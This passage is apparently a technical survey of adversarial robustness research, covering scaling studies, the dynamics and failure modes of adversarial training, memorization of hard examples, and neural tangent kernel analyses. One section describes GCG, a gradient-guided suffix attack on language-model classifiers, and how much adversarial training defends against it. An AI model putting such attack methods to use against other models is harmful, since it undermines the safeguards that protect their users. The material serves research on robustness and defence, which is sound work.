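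Robust memorization assumes that the correct label is the same on the whole ball around an image, which may be false. Yang and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart compared with the perturbation budget, but they measured only distances between existing photographs. An attack creates new images between them, and a perturbed horse may no longer look like a horse even if it is much closer to its original than to any other photograph.

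The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but both are rough. The human study was small, and the trend behind the formula ends at 74%, so reaching 90% means extrapolating over nine more orders of magnitude of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained all their networks with a TRADES penalty weight of 5. If larger networks need a larger weight, as Wu and colleagues found, the formula underestimates how much size can improve robustness. Nobody has shown how strong that effect is with a hundred million training images.

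### Large models without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, including random colour shifts, geometric masks and artistic renditions, and measured how often the alterations turned a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters.

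Larger models usually train on more data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A joint fit reduced the data effect to 0.5 points and left 12.5 for model size. These figures come from models that also differ in architecture, training method and how carefully their data was selected. DINOv2-G, with 1.1 billion parameters and 142 million curated training images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models of similar size, trained on about 155 times as many images, had rates almost as low. The trend with size cannot continue indefinitely, because the fitted line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

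The study does not search for the alterations that are worst for a particular model, and it sets no fixed limit on their size. It therefore measures how models cope with visible changes that an attacker could make without access to the model, which differs from robust accuracy within a small ball. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as future work.

One of their experiments directly compares the effects of training and size. They took ResNet50, a small model that did badly under most alterations, and trained it further on images with geometric masks. It then came close to the accuracy of human participants on one mask, with no additional parameters. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours.

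### Language-model classifiers

Text is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot slightly change every input value. A common attack called GCG adds a short string to the text and repeatedly uses gradients to choose token substitutions in that string. The number of repetitions measures the attacker's effort.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied such attacks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. According to a summary by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger language models are not consistently more robust, although their ordinary accuracy improves with size. At a fixed model size, additional compute helps attackers more than defenders. But defence scales better in larger models, so the balance could eventually shift.

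Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from that work to estimate how much adversarial training a model of a given size needs. The data cover text classifiers built from eight Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, GCG attacked 200 training examples, and the model then trained on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Canale counted the compute used for both training and attacks until GCG succeeded on at most 10% of test examples at two consecutive checks. Clean accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

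On the main task, spam detection, all 16 adversarial training runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew with model size p as p^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large needed about four times the compute, because each example took more compute to process but only about 38% as many examples were needed. Compute for original training grows in proportion to p for these models, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of that compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

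Canale, the sole author, registered the analysis before looking at any results, which rules out some forms of selective reporting. A more serious weakness is that the models were trained differently. The smallest trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that grew stronger slowly, while the largest trained for only 5 rounds against attacks that grew stronger quickly. This difference probably inflates the cost for small models and makes the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but based on those four alone, the exponent could be anything from −0.37 to 0.87.

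The estimate also applies to one family of models and one kind of attack, used for both training and testing. When the classifiers were trained on a weaker attack instead, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target. The test attack always ran for 128 repetitions, so the exponent of 0.60 describes defence against a fixed attacker and does not contradict the finding of Howe and colleagues that attackers gain more from extra compute.

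### Feature counts in narrow and wide networks

Size also affects what adversarial training does inside a network. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features share units, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, because a perturbation aimed at one feature also disturbs those that share its units. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network.

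Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by estimating the number of features in a layer. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. If qᵢ is item i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ qᵢ · ln qᵢ )

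Rarely active items add little to F. Four equally active items give F = 4, while three items with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8.

Bereska and colleagues applied PGD training of increasing strength to networks of various widths. On MNIST, fully connected networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with all ten classes. On harder tasks, networks gained fewer features or lost more. With two classes, the number of features rose by up to 100%, and with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Networks also lost more features on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, than on MNIST with the same number of classes.

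In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the effect differed between layers. The early layers lost up to half their features, while the deep layers ended with up to four times as many as they had before. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

They use "scarcity" for cases where a network has little capacity for its task and loses features under adversarial training, and "abundance" for cases where it has capacity to spare and gains them. The smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues may be an extreme case of scarcity, since a network that gives every image the same label needs no features to tell the digits apart. The hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues does not hold in general, because the wide networks became more robust while their feature counts rose.

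The feature counts depend on the autoencoder and its settings, so they are mainly useful for comparing networks measured in the same way. Bereska and colleagues do not claim that gaining or losing features causes robustness. They also could not explain why, in some networks with three classes, training at ε = 0.1 increased the number of features while training at ε = 0.3 reduced it below its original value. A larger ε makes the task harder, so the stronger training may have moved the same network from abundance into scarcity, but they did not test this.

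## Why training struggles to fit adversarial examples

Gradient descent may not find weights that fit every perturbed training image, even when such weights exist. One reason is that the attack depends on the weights. Every update changes the input gradient, so the perturbation that the network has just learned to withstand may no longer be the one that increases the loss most.

### Three updates against a moving target

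Suppose a linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example at (1, 0.1), which should get a positive score. (A mirrored negative example at (−1, −0.1) would produce the same updates.) With an l∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker lowers the score most by moving each coordinate by 0.5 against the sign of its weight. The loss is 1 minus the score, or zero once the score exceeds 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, each update adds half of the perturbed input to the weights.

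| Update | Weights before | Worst input | Score there, before → after | Worst score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.05) | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.08 → 0.285 | 0.135 |
| 2 | (0.45, −0.15) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.135 → 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0.70, 0.15) | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.29 → 0.495 | 0.445 |

The first update makes the second weight negative, so the attacker switches from lowering x₂ to raising it. The update raises the score at the old worst input by 0.205 but raises the worst score by only 0.055. The worst score takes eight updates to pass 1, whereas five would have been enough if the attacker had kept using the first perturbation.

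The best value for the second weight is zero, because the attacker can give x₂ either sign. Training does not settle there because each update subtracts 0.2 from the weight when it is positive and adds 0.3 when it is negative, however close to zero it already is. A smaller learning rate shrinks these steps but requires more updates.

### Kinks in the loss surface

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which is small when θx is very negative. The worst input is 1 − ε if θ is negative and 1 + ε if it is positive. The slope of the robust loss therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0.

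At ε = 0.6 the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so descent moves θ below zero and the model fits the example. At ε = 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The loss rises in both directions from zero, so the best weight is zero and the model gives every input the same output. Liu and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, setting all weights to zero is also optimal above some perturbation budget.

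For nonlinear models they compared the gradients of the robust loss at two settings of the weights and showed that

change in gradient ≤ L₁ · (distance between the settings) + 2ε · L₂

Here L₁ limits how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights, and L₂ limits how fast it changes with the input. The first term vanishes as the two weight settings approach each other, but the second does not, so the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump. In the one-weight example, L₂ is 1/2 at θ = 0, and the jump is 2ε · 1/2 = ε. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption behind L₁, but Liu and colleagues argue that the jumps still grow with ε.

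The experiments used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. During the first 2,000 updates, larger perturbation budgets produced smaller gradients, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the robust training error fell slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradients had almost vanished under standard training but were larger at larger budgets. The weights were still fluctuating when training ended. Larger budgets also led to sharper minima, where the robust loss rose more steeply as the weights moved away.

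To check whether changing perturbations cause this steepness, Liu and colleagues moved the trained weights slightly in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found. The perturbations and the robust error stayed nearly the same along a random line through weight space, but along the line on which the loss curves most, the perturbations differed greatly and the error rose sharply. This is good evidence that the moving target in the small example also exists in deep networks.

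A large perturbation budget can also stop training altogether. Adversarial training favors units that output zero for every training image, because perturbations don't affect them. If a whole layer consists of such units, no gradient passes through it and the network's output is constant. This usually happens in narrow networks at large budgets, and it may explain why the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues gave every digit the same label. Lack of capacity cannot always explain why small networks fail, because researchers have produced small robust networks by pruning large ones.

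Raising the perturbation budget gradually from zero to its target avoids some of these problems. The table compares a constant budget with one that rises linearly. The attack is a 100-step version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Network and target budget | Clean error, constant → rising | Robust error, constant → rising |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | 1.56% → 1.06% | 15.2% → 13.9% |
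| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.3% → 23.6% | 58.2% → 57.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.6% → 18.6% | 57.3% → 55.7% |

Of the three improvements in robust error, only the one for ResNet-18 is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The gains in clean accuracy for the other two networks are more convincing. On MNIST, a rising budget also made the choice of learning rate matter less, but gradually raising the learning rate did not have this effect. Liu and colleagues report a much lower robust error for ResNet-18, 49.7%, when they restarted the schedule twice and combined the three resulting networks. Most of that gain came from combining networks, since the same procedure with a constant budget reached 50.3%.

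### Exact dynamics in a linear model

In deep networks, part of the difficulty in fitting adversarial examples could come from an imperfect attack. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, removes this possibility by studying models in which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Each model's output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the data come from one or two Gaussian distributions, and every update uses a new example. Under an ℓ2 attack, the worst perturbation always lies along the current weight vector, so it changes direction whenever the weight vector does. As the input dimension grows, the robust loss follows a curve that Sabelli predicts with a system of differential equations.

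With squared loss and one cloud, adversarial training behaves almost like ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights, except that the learning rate and the penalty both change during training. Let q be the length of the weight vector divided by the typical prediction error on clean inputs. If γ is the learning rate that the trainer has set, the effective values are

learning rate: γ · (1 + 0.8εq)

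penalty: (ε² + 0.8ε/q) / (1 + 0.8εq)

where 0.8 stands for √(2/π). At ε = 0.5, a network with q = 0.1 has an effective learning rate of 1.04γ and a penalty of about 4.1. At q = 10 the learning rate is 5γ and the penalty is 0.058. A trainer who never touches the settings therefore gets a heavy penalty while the weights are small and a high learning rate once the model fits well.

The heavy penalty is consistent with the slow start that Liu and colleagues observed. As the weights approach zero, the penalty's pull towards zero stays at about 0.8ε times the typical error. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and the labels contain no noise, Sabelli's formulas imply that this pull outweighs the pull from the data once ε exceeds 1.25. Zero weights are then optimal, as in the one-weight example.

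The end of training is difficult for a different reason. In standard least squares without noise, any constant learning rate below a known threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under attack, because the largest safe rate falls to zero at the optimum. The analysis does not cover networks with trained hidden layers, where the worst perturbation can jump between many more places.

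### The one-step shortcut

Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but it can lower the training loss by distorting the loss surface so that FGSM's single step misses the perturbation with the highest loss.

A single ReLU unit is enough to do this. Let t be the change in one pixel as a fraction of ε, and suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 0.5 − 1.5t. At t = 1 the lead is −1, so the attack succeeds. Now add one unit:

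g(t) = 0.5 − 1.5t + 3 · ReLU(t − 0.5)

The slope at t = 0 is still −1.5, so FGSM still jumps to t = 1. The lead there is now 0.5, the same as without perturbation, so the training loss makes the network look robust. But at t = 0.5 the lead is −0.25, and PGD with steps of 0.2 finds an error on its second step, at t = 0.4.

This kind of bending can explain why Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network withstood FGSM but failed against PGD every time. When robustness to PGD collapses during one-step training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, because the network fails against PGD on its training images too.

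One remedy is to start the step at a random point in the ball, as Wong, Rice and Kolter did in 2020 with fast adversarial training. They used a step of 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. In the one-pixel example, a step of 1.25ε from a random start lands on a misclassified point one time in six. Training penalizes the shortcut in those cases, but most updates still use correctly classified points.

Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in the same year, penalizes the bend itself by adding a penalty when the input gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have different directions. In the example, the slope has the opposite sign for every t above 0.5, a quarter of the allowed range, so the penalty would discourage the extra unit. A surface that is nearly linear across the ball incurs almost no penalty, and one step on it finds nearly the worst point.

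Some networks trained on such imperfect perturbations, which take little compute to generate, withstand stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues point out that their account of the loss surface does not explain this robustness, because these training methods never solve the inner maximization.

### Fitting random labels under attack

Training on random labels severely tests whether a method can fit its training set, because the network can no longer use patterns shared by images of a class. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10, a 28-layer WideResNet of width factor 10 and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. With true labels, both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD training failed to converge.

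TRADES succeeded, so the network has enough capacity to fit even random labels on the perturbed images, and PGD training must fail for another reason. Dong and colleagues tried larger networks, other optimizers and other learning rates without success. FGSM training and fast adversarial training also failed. PGD training succeeded only when they reduced the perturbation budget to 1/255, and it failed at 2/255. They found the same contrast between TRADES and PGD training on two other datasets, with two other architectures and under an l2 attack, although TRADES did not quite reach 100% on the SVHN house-number dataset.

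Dong and colleagues also report that common regularization methods do not significantly affect the ability of TRADES to memorize. Their own figures for robust accuracy on the training images suggest a larger effect:

| Regularization | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
| Random crops and flips | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Crops, flips and weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

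All four networks fit nearly everything when the labels are true, but when the labels are random, training with the usual combination of crops, flips and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) leaves almost a third of the perturbed images unfitted. Random crops give the network a slightly different image each time, so it has more to memorize when the labels follow no pattern.

TRADES succeeds because the network memorizes the images first and then extends each image's label to the ball of perturbed images around it, whereas PGD training has to do both at once. Early in TRADES training, the gradient of the clean loss is much larger than that of the penalty for instability. For the first 25 epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy on unperturbed images rises while robust accuracy does not.

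Dong and colleagues proved a bound on gradient jumps much like that of Liu and colleagues, with the same term proportional to ε. A similar bound holds for TRADES, but with a different constant, so the theory alone does not show whether PGD training or TRADES is more stable. In their measurements, moving the initial weights slightly in a random direction changed the gradient of the PGD loss abruptly, while the gradients of the TRADES loss and the clean loss changed more smoothly. PGD training's gradients for the same data also agreed less in direction from one epoch to the next.

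An experiment by Dong and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a network on a mixture of clean loss and PGD loss, raising the share of PGD loss from 0 to 1, and the network fitted the random labels. Training ended on the same loss that the network had failed to minimize before, so a good solution existed, and the usual starting point had kept training from reaching it.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, TRADES could still fit random labels, but at 32/255 neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with true labels. Dong and colleagues also attribute this to unstable gradients, but some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.212 between the closest training images with different labels, so balls of radius 32/255 ≈ 0.125 around those images overlap. It is unclear how many images this affects.

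### Mislabelled and atypical images

Ordinary datasets also contain some wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, inspected the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images that robustly trained networks misclassified. Some were mislabelled, and adversarial training and TRADES had not fitted those labels, whereas standard training fits practically all of them.

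Not fitting a wrong label can make the images around it less vulnerable to attack. Sanyal and colleagues proved this for data that lie in small balls, each containing a single class. If the training set is large enough, every ball is likely to contain at least one mislabelled example, and a classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that example. Every point in a ball of radius r is at most 2r from it, so an attacker who can move a point by 2r can always reach an error.

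Suppose 100 such balls of equal probability cover all the data, and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, the theorem gives a 95% chance that every input is vulnerable at that budget. The classifier may still be almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs, because it can be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

The theorem holds for any kind of classifier, but its assumption about the data is strong. Photographs of one class don't obviously fall into a few clusters as small as the usual perturbation budget. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorized label noise alone would make them. They attribute some of the remaining vulnerability to the simple decision boundaries that standard training tends to produce.

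Robust training also fails to fit some correctly labelled images. The network may treat an unusual picture of a dog much like a mislabelled picture of a cat, and fit neither. The test set also contains unusual dogs, so Sanyal and colleagues think this is part of why robust training lowers clean accuracy.

### What happens when a network fits the hard examples

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined how fitting hard adversarial examples affects a network. They ranked the training images by average loss over the whole of training. The easiest images in a class looked alike, while the hardest were varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled. The ranking seems to depend mainly on the data. When Dong and colleagues compared the losses of two independently trained networks, the rank correlation was 0.85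 for the same architecture and 0.78 for different ones.

Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, choosing the easiest, the hardest or a random sample, with equal numbers from each class. After PGD training on the hardest images, robust test accuracy was close to chance, even with longer training or other optimizers. Standard training and FGSM training on their hardest 10,000 images gave test accuracy well above chance.

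That contrast suggests that hard images are especially harmful under a strong attack, but the comparison is not direct. Liu and colleagues measured difficulty separately for each training method, so the three sets of hardest images were different.

Their theory extends the law of robustness of Bubeck and Sellke to groups of examples with different amounts of label noise. If a network fits a group to a robust training loss of C, its Lipschitz constant must be at least proportional to

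(σ² + h² − C) · √(nd/p)

apart from constants and logarithms. Here σ² is the noise in the group's labels, and h measures how much the output must still vary inside the training balls. The bound applies only when the bracket is positive, which means that the network has to fit the group well. It rises as the loss falls, and it is higher for noisier groups. If h is negligible and the fit is perfect, a group with σ² = 0.13 requires a constant 13 times as large as a group with σ² = 0.01.

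Estimates for the trained networks go in the same direction. The values below are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, in units of 10,000:

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random 10,000 | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

At the usual budget, the bound for the hardest images is 39 times that for the easiest. Such upper bounds can be far above the true constant, as Khromov and Singh's measurements showed, and they grow when a network merely scales up its outputs. Dong and colleagues divided a similar bound by the margin of the outputs, which removes the effect of scale, and found that the result did not predict the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Some networks trained on random labels even had lower values than networks trained on true ones. The evidence is therefore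 stronger for a link between hard examples and poor generalization than for the claim that steepness causes poor generalization.

Liu and colleagues derived the link for a linear classifier without using the Lipschitz constant. They considered pairs of Gaussian clouds at different distances from the decision boundary, in a setting with many more dimensions than examples. Training on the closer clouds, which are harder to separate, gives a higher robust test error than training on the distant ones, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget.

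### When resistance is useful

High loss on a perturbed training example can be a defect of training or a safeguard. It is a defect if another way of optimizing the same objective improves both the fit and the results on new images. Gradually raising the perturbation budget did this, at least for ResNet-18, where robust test error fell by 1.6 points with no change in architecture or data.

The evidence favours fitting mislabelled or ambiguous images less closely. Dong and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones, which prevents the network from becoming very confident about hard examples late in training. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6%. The penalty may have other effects too, but the result is evidence against fitting every training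 example completely.

Hard examples can help training. When Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones in stages, robust test accuracy improved, provided that they stopped training early enough. An unusual but correctly labelled image of a dog still carries information about dogs, but its loss can be as high as that of a mislabelled cat, so removing every high-loss example would discard useful images too.

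## Lazy training, feature learning and the order in which features are learned

Gradient descent fits some patterns in the training data much sooner than others, and the order affects how vulnerable a network is at each stage. In lazy training the order follows from a short calculation, because the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀. Let ∇f be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients:

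Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

It is large when a weight change that raises the output at x also raises it at x′.

Suppose that training reduces half the sum of squared errors with a very small learning rate η. Let r be the list of errors (output minus label) on the n training examples. Each error moves the weights along its own example's gradient, and this movement changes the output at every other example in proportion to the kernel. The errors therefore change at the rate

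dr/dt = −η · Θ · r

where Θ now stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training examples. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of errors that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. The error along that pattern shrinks exponentially:

error at time t = (error at the start) · exp(−ηλt)

In lazy training the kernel stays constant, so these rates never change. If one eigenvalue is a hundred times another, the error associated with the larger eigenvalue falls to 1% of its starting value by the time the error associated with the smaller one has fallen to 95.5%. The latter error takes a hundred times as long to reach 1%.

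An example with four training points shows how this can affect robustness. The points (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (−1, 0.1) have label 1, and (−1, −0.1) has label −1. The model is linear, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with its parameters initialized to zero. Each coordinate has the same sign as the label on three of the four points, but the kernel eigenvalue is 4 for the constant and for x₁, and 0.04 for x₂. A perturbation of l∞ norm at most 0.2 can reverse the sign of x₂ but not that of x₁.

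When the error along x₁ has fallen to 1%, the weights (b, w₁, w₂) are about (0.50, 0.50, 0.22). The model classifies all four points correctly, and two of them withstand every perturbation within the budget. By the end of training, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 5) and the mean squared error has fallen from 0.48 to 0.25, but only one point withstands every such perturbation.

### Robust features early, fragile features late

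Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for the order in which features are learned in the kernels of image classifiers. They used formulas for infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays constant during training. They split the final prediction into one function per eigenvector of the kernel and treated each function as a feature. They measured a feature's usefulness by its accuracy when used alone to classify held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy under an FGSM attack aimed at it.

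On MNIST, and on the cars and airplanes of CIFAR-10, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. The fourth feature seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other features among the first 100 were useful but not robust, and looked random to people. A lazily trained network learns features with larger eigenvalues faster, so it learns mostly robust features first and adds non-robust ones later. This explains how standard training can make such a network more vulnerable while its clean accuracy still improves, which is a reason to consider stopping training early.

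This calculation does not explain why adversarial training is slow, because the robust features of these kernels are the ones gradient descent learns fastest. It also assumes fixed training inputs, whereas adversarial training replaces them at every update. A function that is correct throughout the perturbation ball around every training input may need components with small eigenvalues, even if the features with large eigenvalues are individually robust.

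Tsilivis and Kempe also tested whether deleting a classifier's fragile features makes it robust. They ranked the features by robustness and kept only the top ones. For cars and airplanes this gave some robustness, and an intermediate number of features worked best. For the ten MNIST digits, they could not get useful accuracy without losing the robustness. Apparently, the robust features of a standard classifier are not enough to make a robust one.

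The kernel describes the vulnerability of real networks that train lazily. Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units at a small learning rate and attacked them with perturbations computed from the kernel formula. These lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the networks' own gradients, eventually to zero. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can compute the kernel perturbations before training starts.

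### How the kernel changes during training

The kernel of an ordinary image classifier changes during training. Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), recomputed the kernel of a ResNet-18 from its current weights as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. When they switched from standard to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, though far less than at the beginning.

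In a smaller convolutional network, Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel rotated faster under adversarial training and stabilized earlier. They also found that its 20 largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of the total, which they interpret as greater reliance on robust features. Loo and colleagues report an apparently opposite result, a higher effective rank, meaning that the total is spread more evenly across the eigenvalues.

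Both results can be true, because the first measure squares the eigenvalues and the second does not. For example, one kernel could have 40 equal eigenvalues, and another could have one eigenvalue holding 20% of the total and 200 others holding 0.4% each. The 20 largest eigenvalues make up 50% of the sum of squares in the first kernel and 93% in the second, but the effective rank also rises from 40 to about 114. The two results also came from different networks, so they may be unrelated.

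Loo and colleagues then separated the features from the classifier built on them. They froze the kernel at a chosen epoch, discarded the network's output up to that point, and trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 4/255:

| Source of the frozen kernel | New classifier trained on clean images | New classifier trained on PGD examples |
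|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 34.1% / 0.0% | 10.5% / 6.3% |
| 100 epochs of standard training | 85.1% / 41.4% | 84.9% / 76.2% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7% / 55.5% | 81.2% / 57.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% and 51.8%. Features from adversarial training therefore made the new classifier robust even though it trained only on clean images. The features had to stay frozen for the full effect. With a kernel from epoch 10, the linear classifier reached 62.1% robust accuracy, but continuing to train all the weights on clean images gave only about 45%.

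The middle row is more surprising. A network has almost no robust accuracy after standard training, but a new classifier on its final features reached 41.4%, with large differences between runs. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network's output is the sum of contributions from every kernel it has had during training, and that it fits most of the data while the kernel is still fragile. If so, the fragile contributions in ResNet-18 come early in training, whereas a network with a constant kernel learns fragile features late. The claim that networks become vulnerable late in training is therefore well supported only for lazy networks.

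Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for the 76.2%. They note that the PGD attack was designed for ordinary networks and may miss perturbations that would fool a classifier with a frozen kernel. Until someone tries other attacks, it is safer to treat the figure as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Why lazy networks are vulnerable

The argument that lazy training itself causes vulnerability starts with untrained networks. According to Wang and colleagues, Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that several gradient steps find small l2 perturbations that fool random ReLU networks, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that a single step is enough for a wide network with one hidden layer.

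A rough calculation shows why one step can be enough. Take the network

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ · ReLU(wₛ · x)

where each aₛ is 1 or −1 at random, the entries of each wₛ are standard Gaussian numbers, and the input x has length 1. The output typically has size √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, for any d. The input gradient has length about √(d/2), or 20 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. A step of length 0.71/20 ≈ 0.036 against the sign of the output therefore brings it to about zero, and a slightly longer step flips the prediction. In general the required length is about 1/√d. A random step of the same length would typically change the output by only 0.025.

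Wang and colleagues extended this to trained networks in which each unit's weights have moved by at most C/√m. The m units together can then change the output by at most (1/√m) · m · C/√m = C, so the output stays of constant size. The gradient stays long because only about √m units switch on or off at a given input, too few to cancel its random part. The remaining step is to show that the gradient hardly changes along the attack, and this is where the proof needs the width to satisfy, up to constants,

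d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ exp(d^0.24)

Under these conditions, a gradient step of length proportional to 1/√d flips the prediction at any given input with high probability over the random initialization. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, the robust error is then at least 90% at a perturbation budget of about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying all the trained weights by a positive factor does not change the predicted labels, so the result also holds for lazy networks whose weights have been rescaled to lie far from initialization.

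With all constants set to 1, no network meets the width condition for MNIST, because the lower limit is about 9 million units and the upper limit is about 140. The lower limit falls below the upper one only when d reaches roughly 3 million. The constants could change these figures a lot, but the theorem is best read as a statement about very high dimensions, so evidence for networks of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

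Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. They used images of d = 25 to 784 pixels and networks of width m = 1,000 to 100,000, and stopped training if any unit's weights moved further than C/√m, with C between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction shrank like 1/√d, as the theory predicts, and was longer when the weights could move further.

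A second test used PGD training and pulled the weights back into the allowed region after each update. At width 1,000 and C = 10, robust accuracy fell abruptly to zero at a perturbation budget slightly above 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size digits. With the budget fixed at 0.2, networks whose weights could move slightly further than 25/√m became completely robust to PGD, while those whose weights could move much less had zero robust accuracy.

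At width 1,000, that threshold is 0.79, less than 3% of the typical initial length of a unit's weight vector (28). Movement of this size is still large compared with wₛ · x, which is typically about 1 for an input x of length 1. Training can therefore switch many units on or off and change the output by up to 25, far more than the initial 0.71. Telling two digits apart is an easy task, so these results don't show how far the weights would have to move to make a CIFAR-10 classifier robust.

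### Convergence near the starting weights

An earlier theorem seems to point the other way. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training succeeds while the weights stay near their starting values. The theorem covers deep ReLU networks of width m in which each layer's weights stay within R/√m of where they started. If the network is wide enough, then at some point in training its loss under the training attack is at most τ above the lowest robust loss achievable in that region.

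The attack can be arbitrary, so its perturbations may change abruptly when the weights change. The proof handles this by treating the attacker as an opponent who chooses a new loss at every step, and it relies on the network being nearly linear in its weights near their initial values. The width must be of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ or d², whichever is larger. For H = 2, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the first expression is over 600 billion.

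This guarantee is useful only if some network in the region has a low robust loss. Gao and colleagues argue that one exists, by finding a robust function in the space the kernel defines and approximating it with a sufficiently wide network. Wang and colleagues reply that this assumes such a function exists, which their own theorem suggests is false. They add that the result of Gao and colleagues concerns training error, while their own concerns new inputs.

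The two results may still be compatible. In general, the approximation argument requires a width exponential in d, which exceeds the upper limit in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Its region can also be larger, because a robust fit may exist only when R is large. Gao and colleagues also initialize their one-hidden-layer network with pairs of identical units that have opposite output weights, so the output and its input gradient both start at zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues call the differences between the settings potentially unimportant, but their proof relies on a random initial input gradient of order √d, which the pairing removes.

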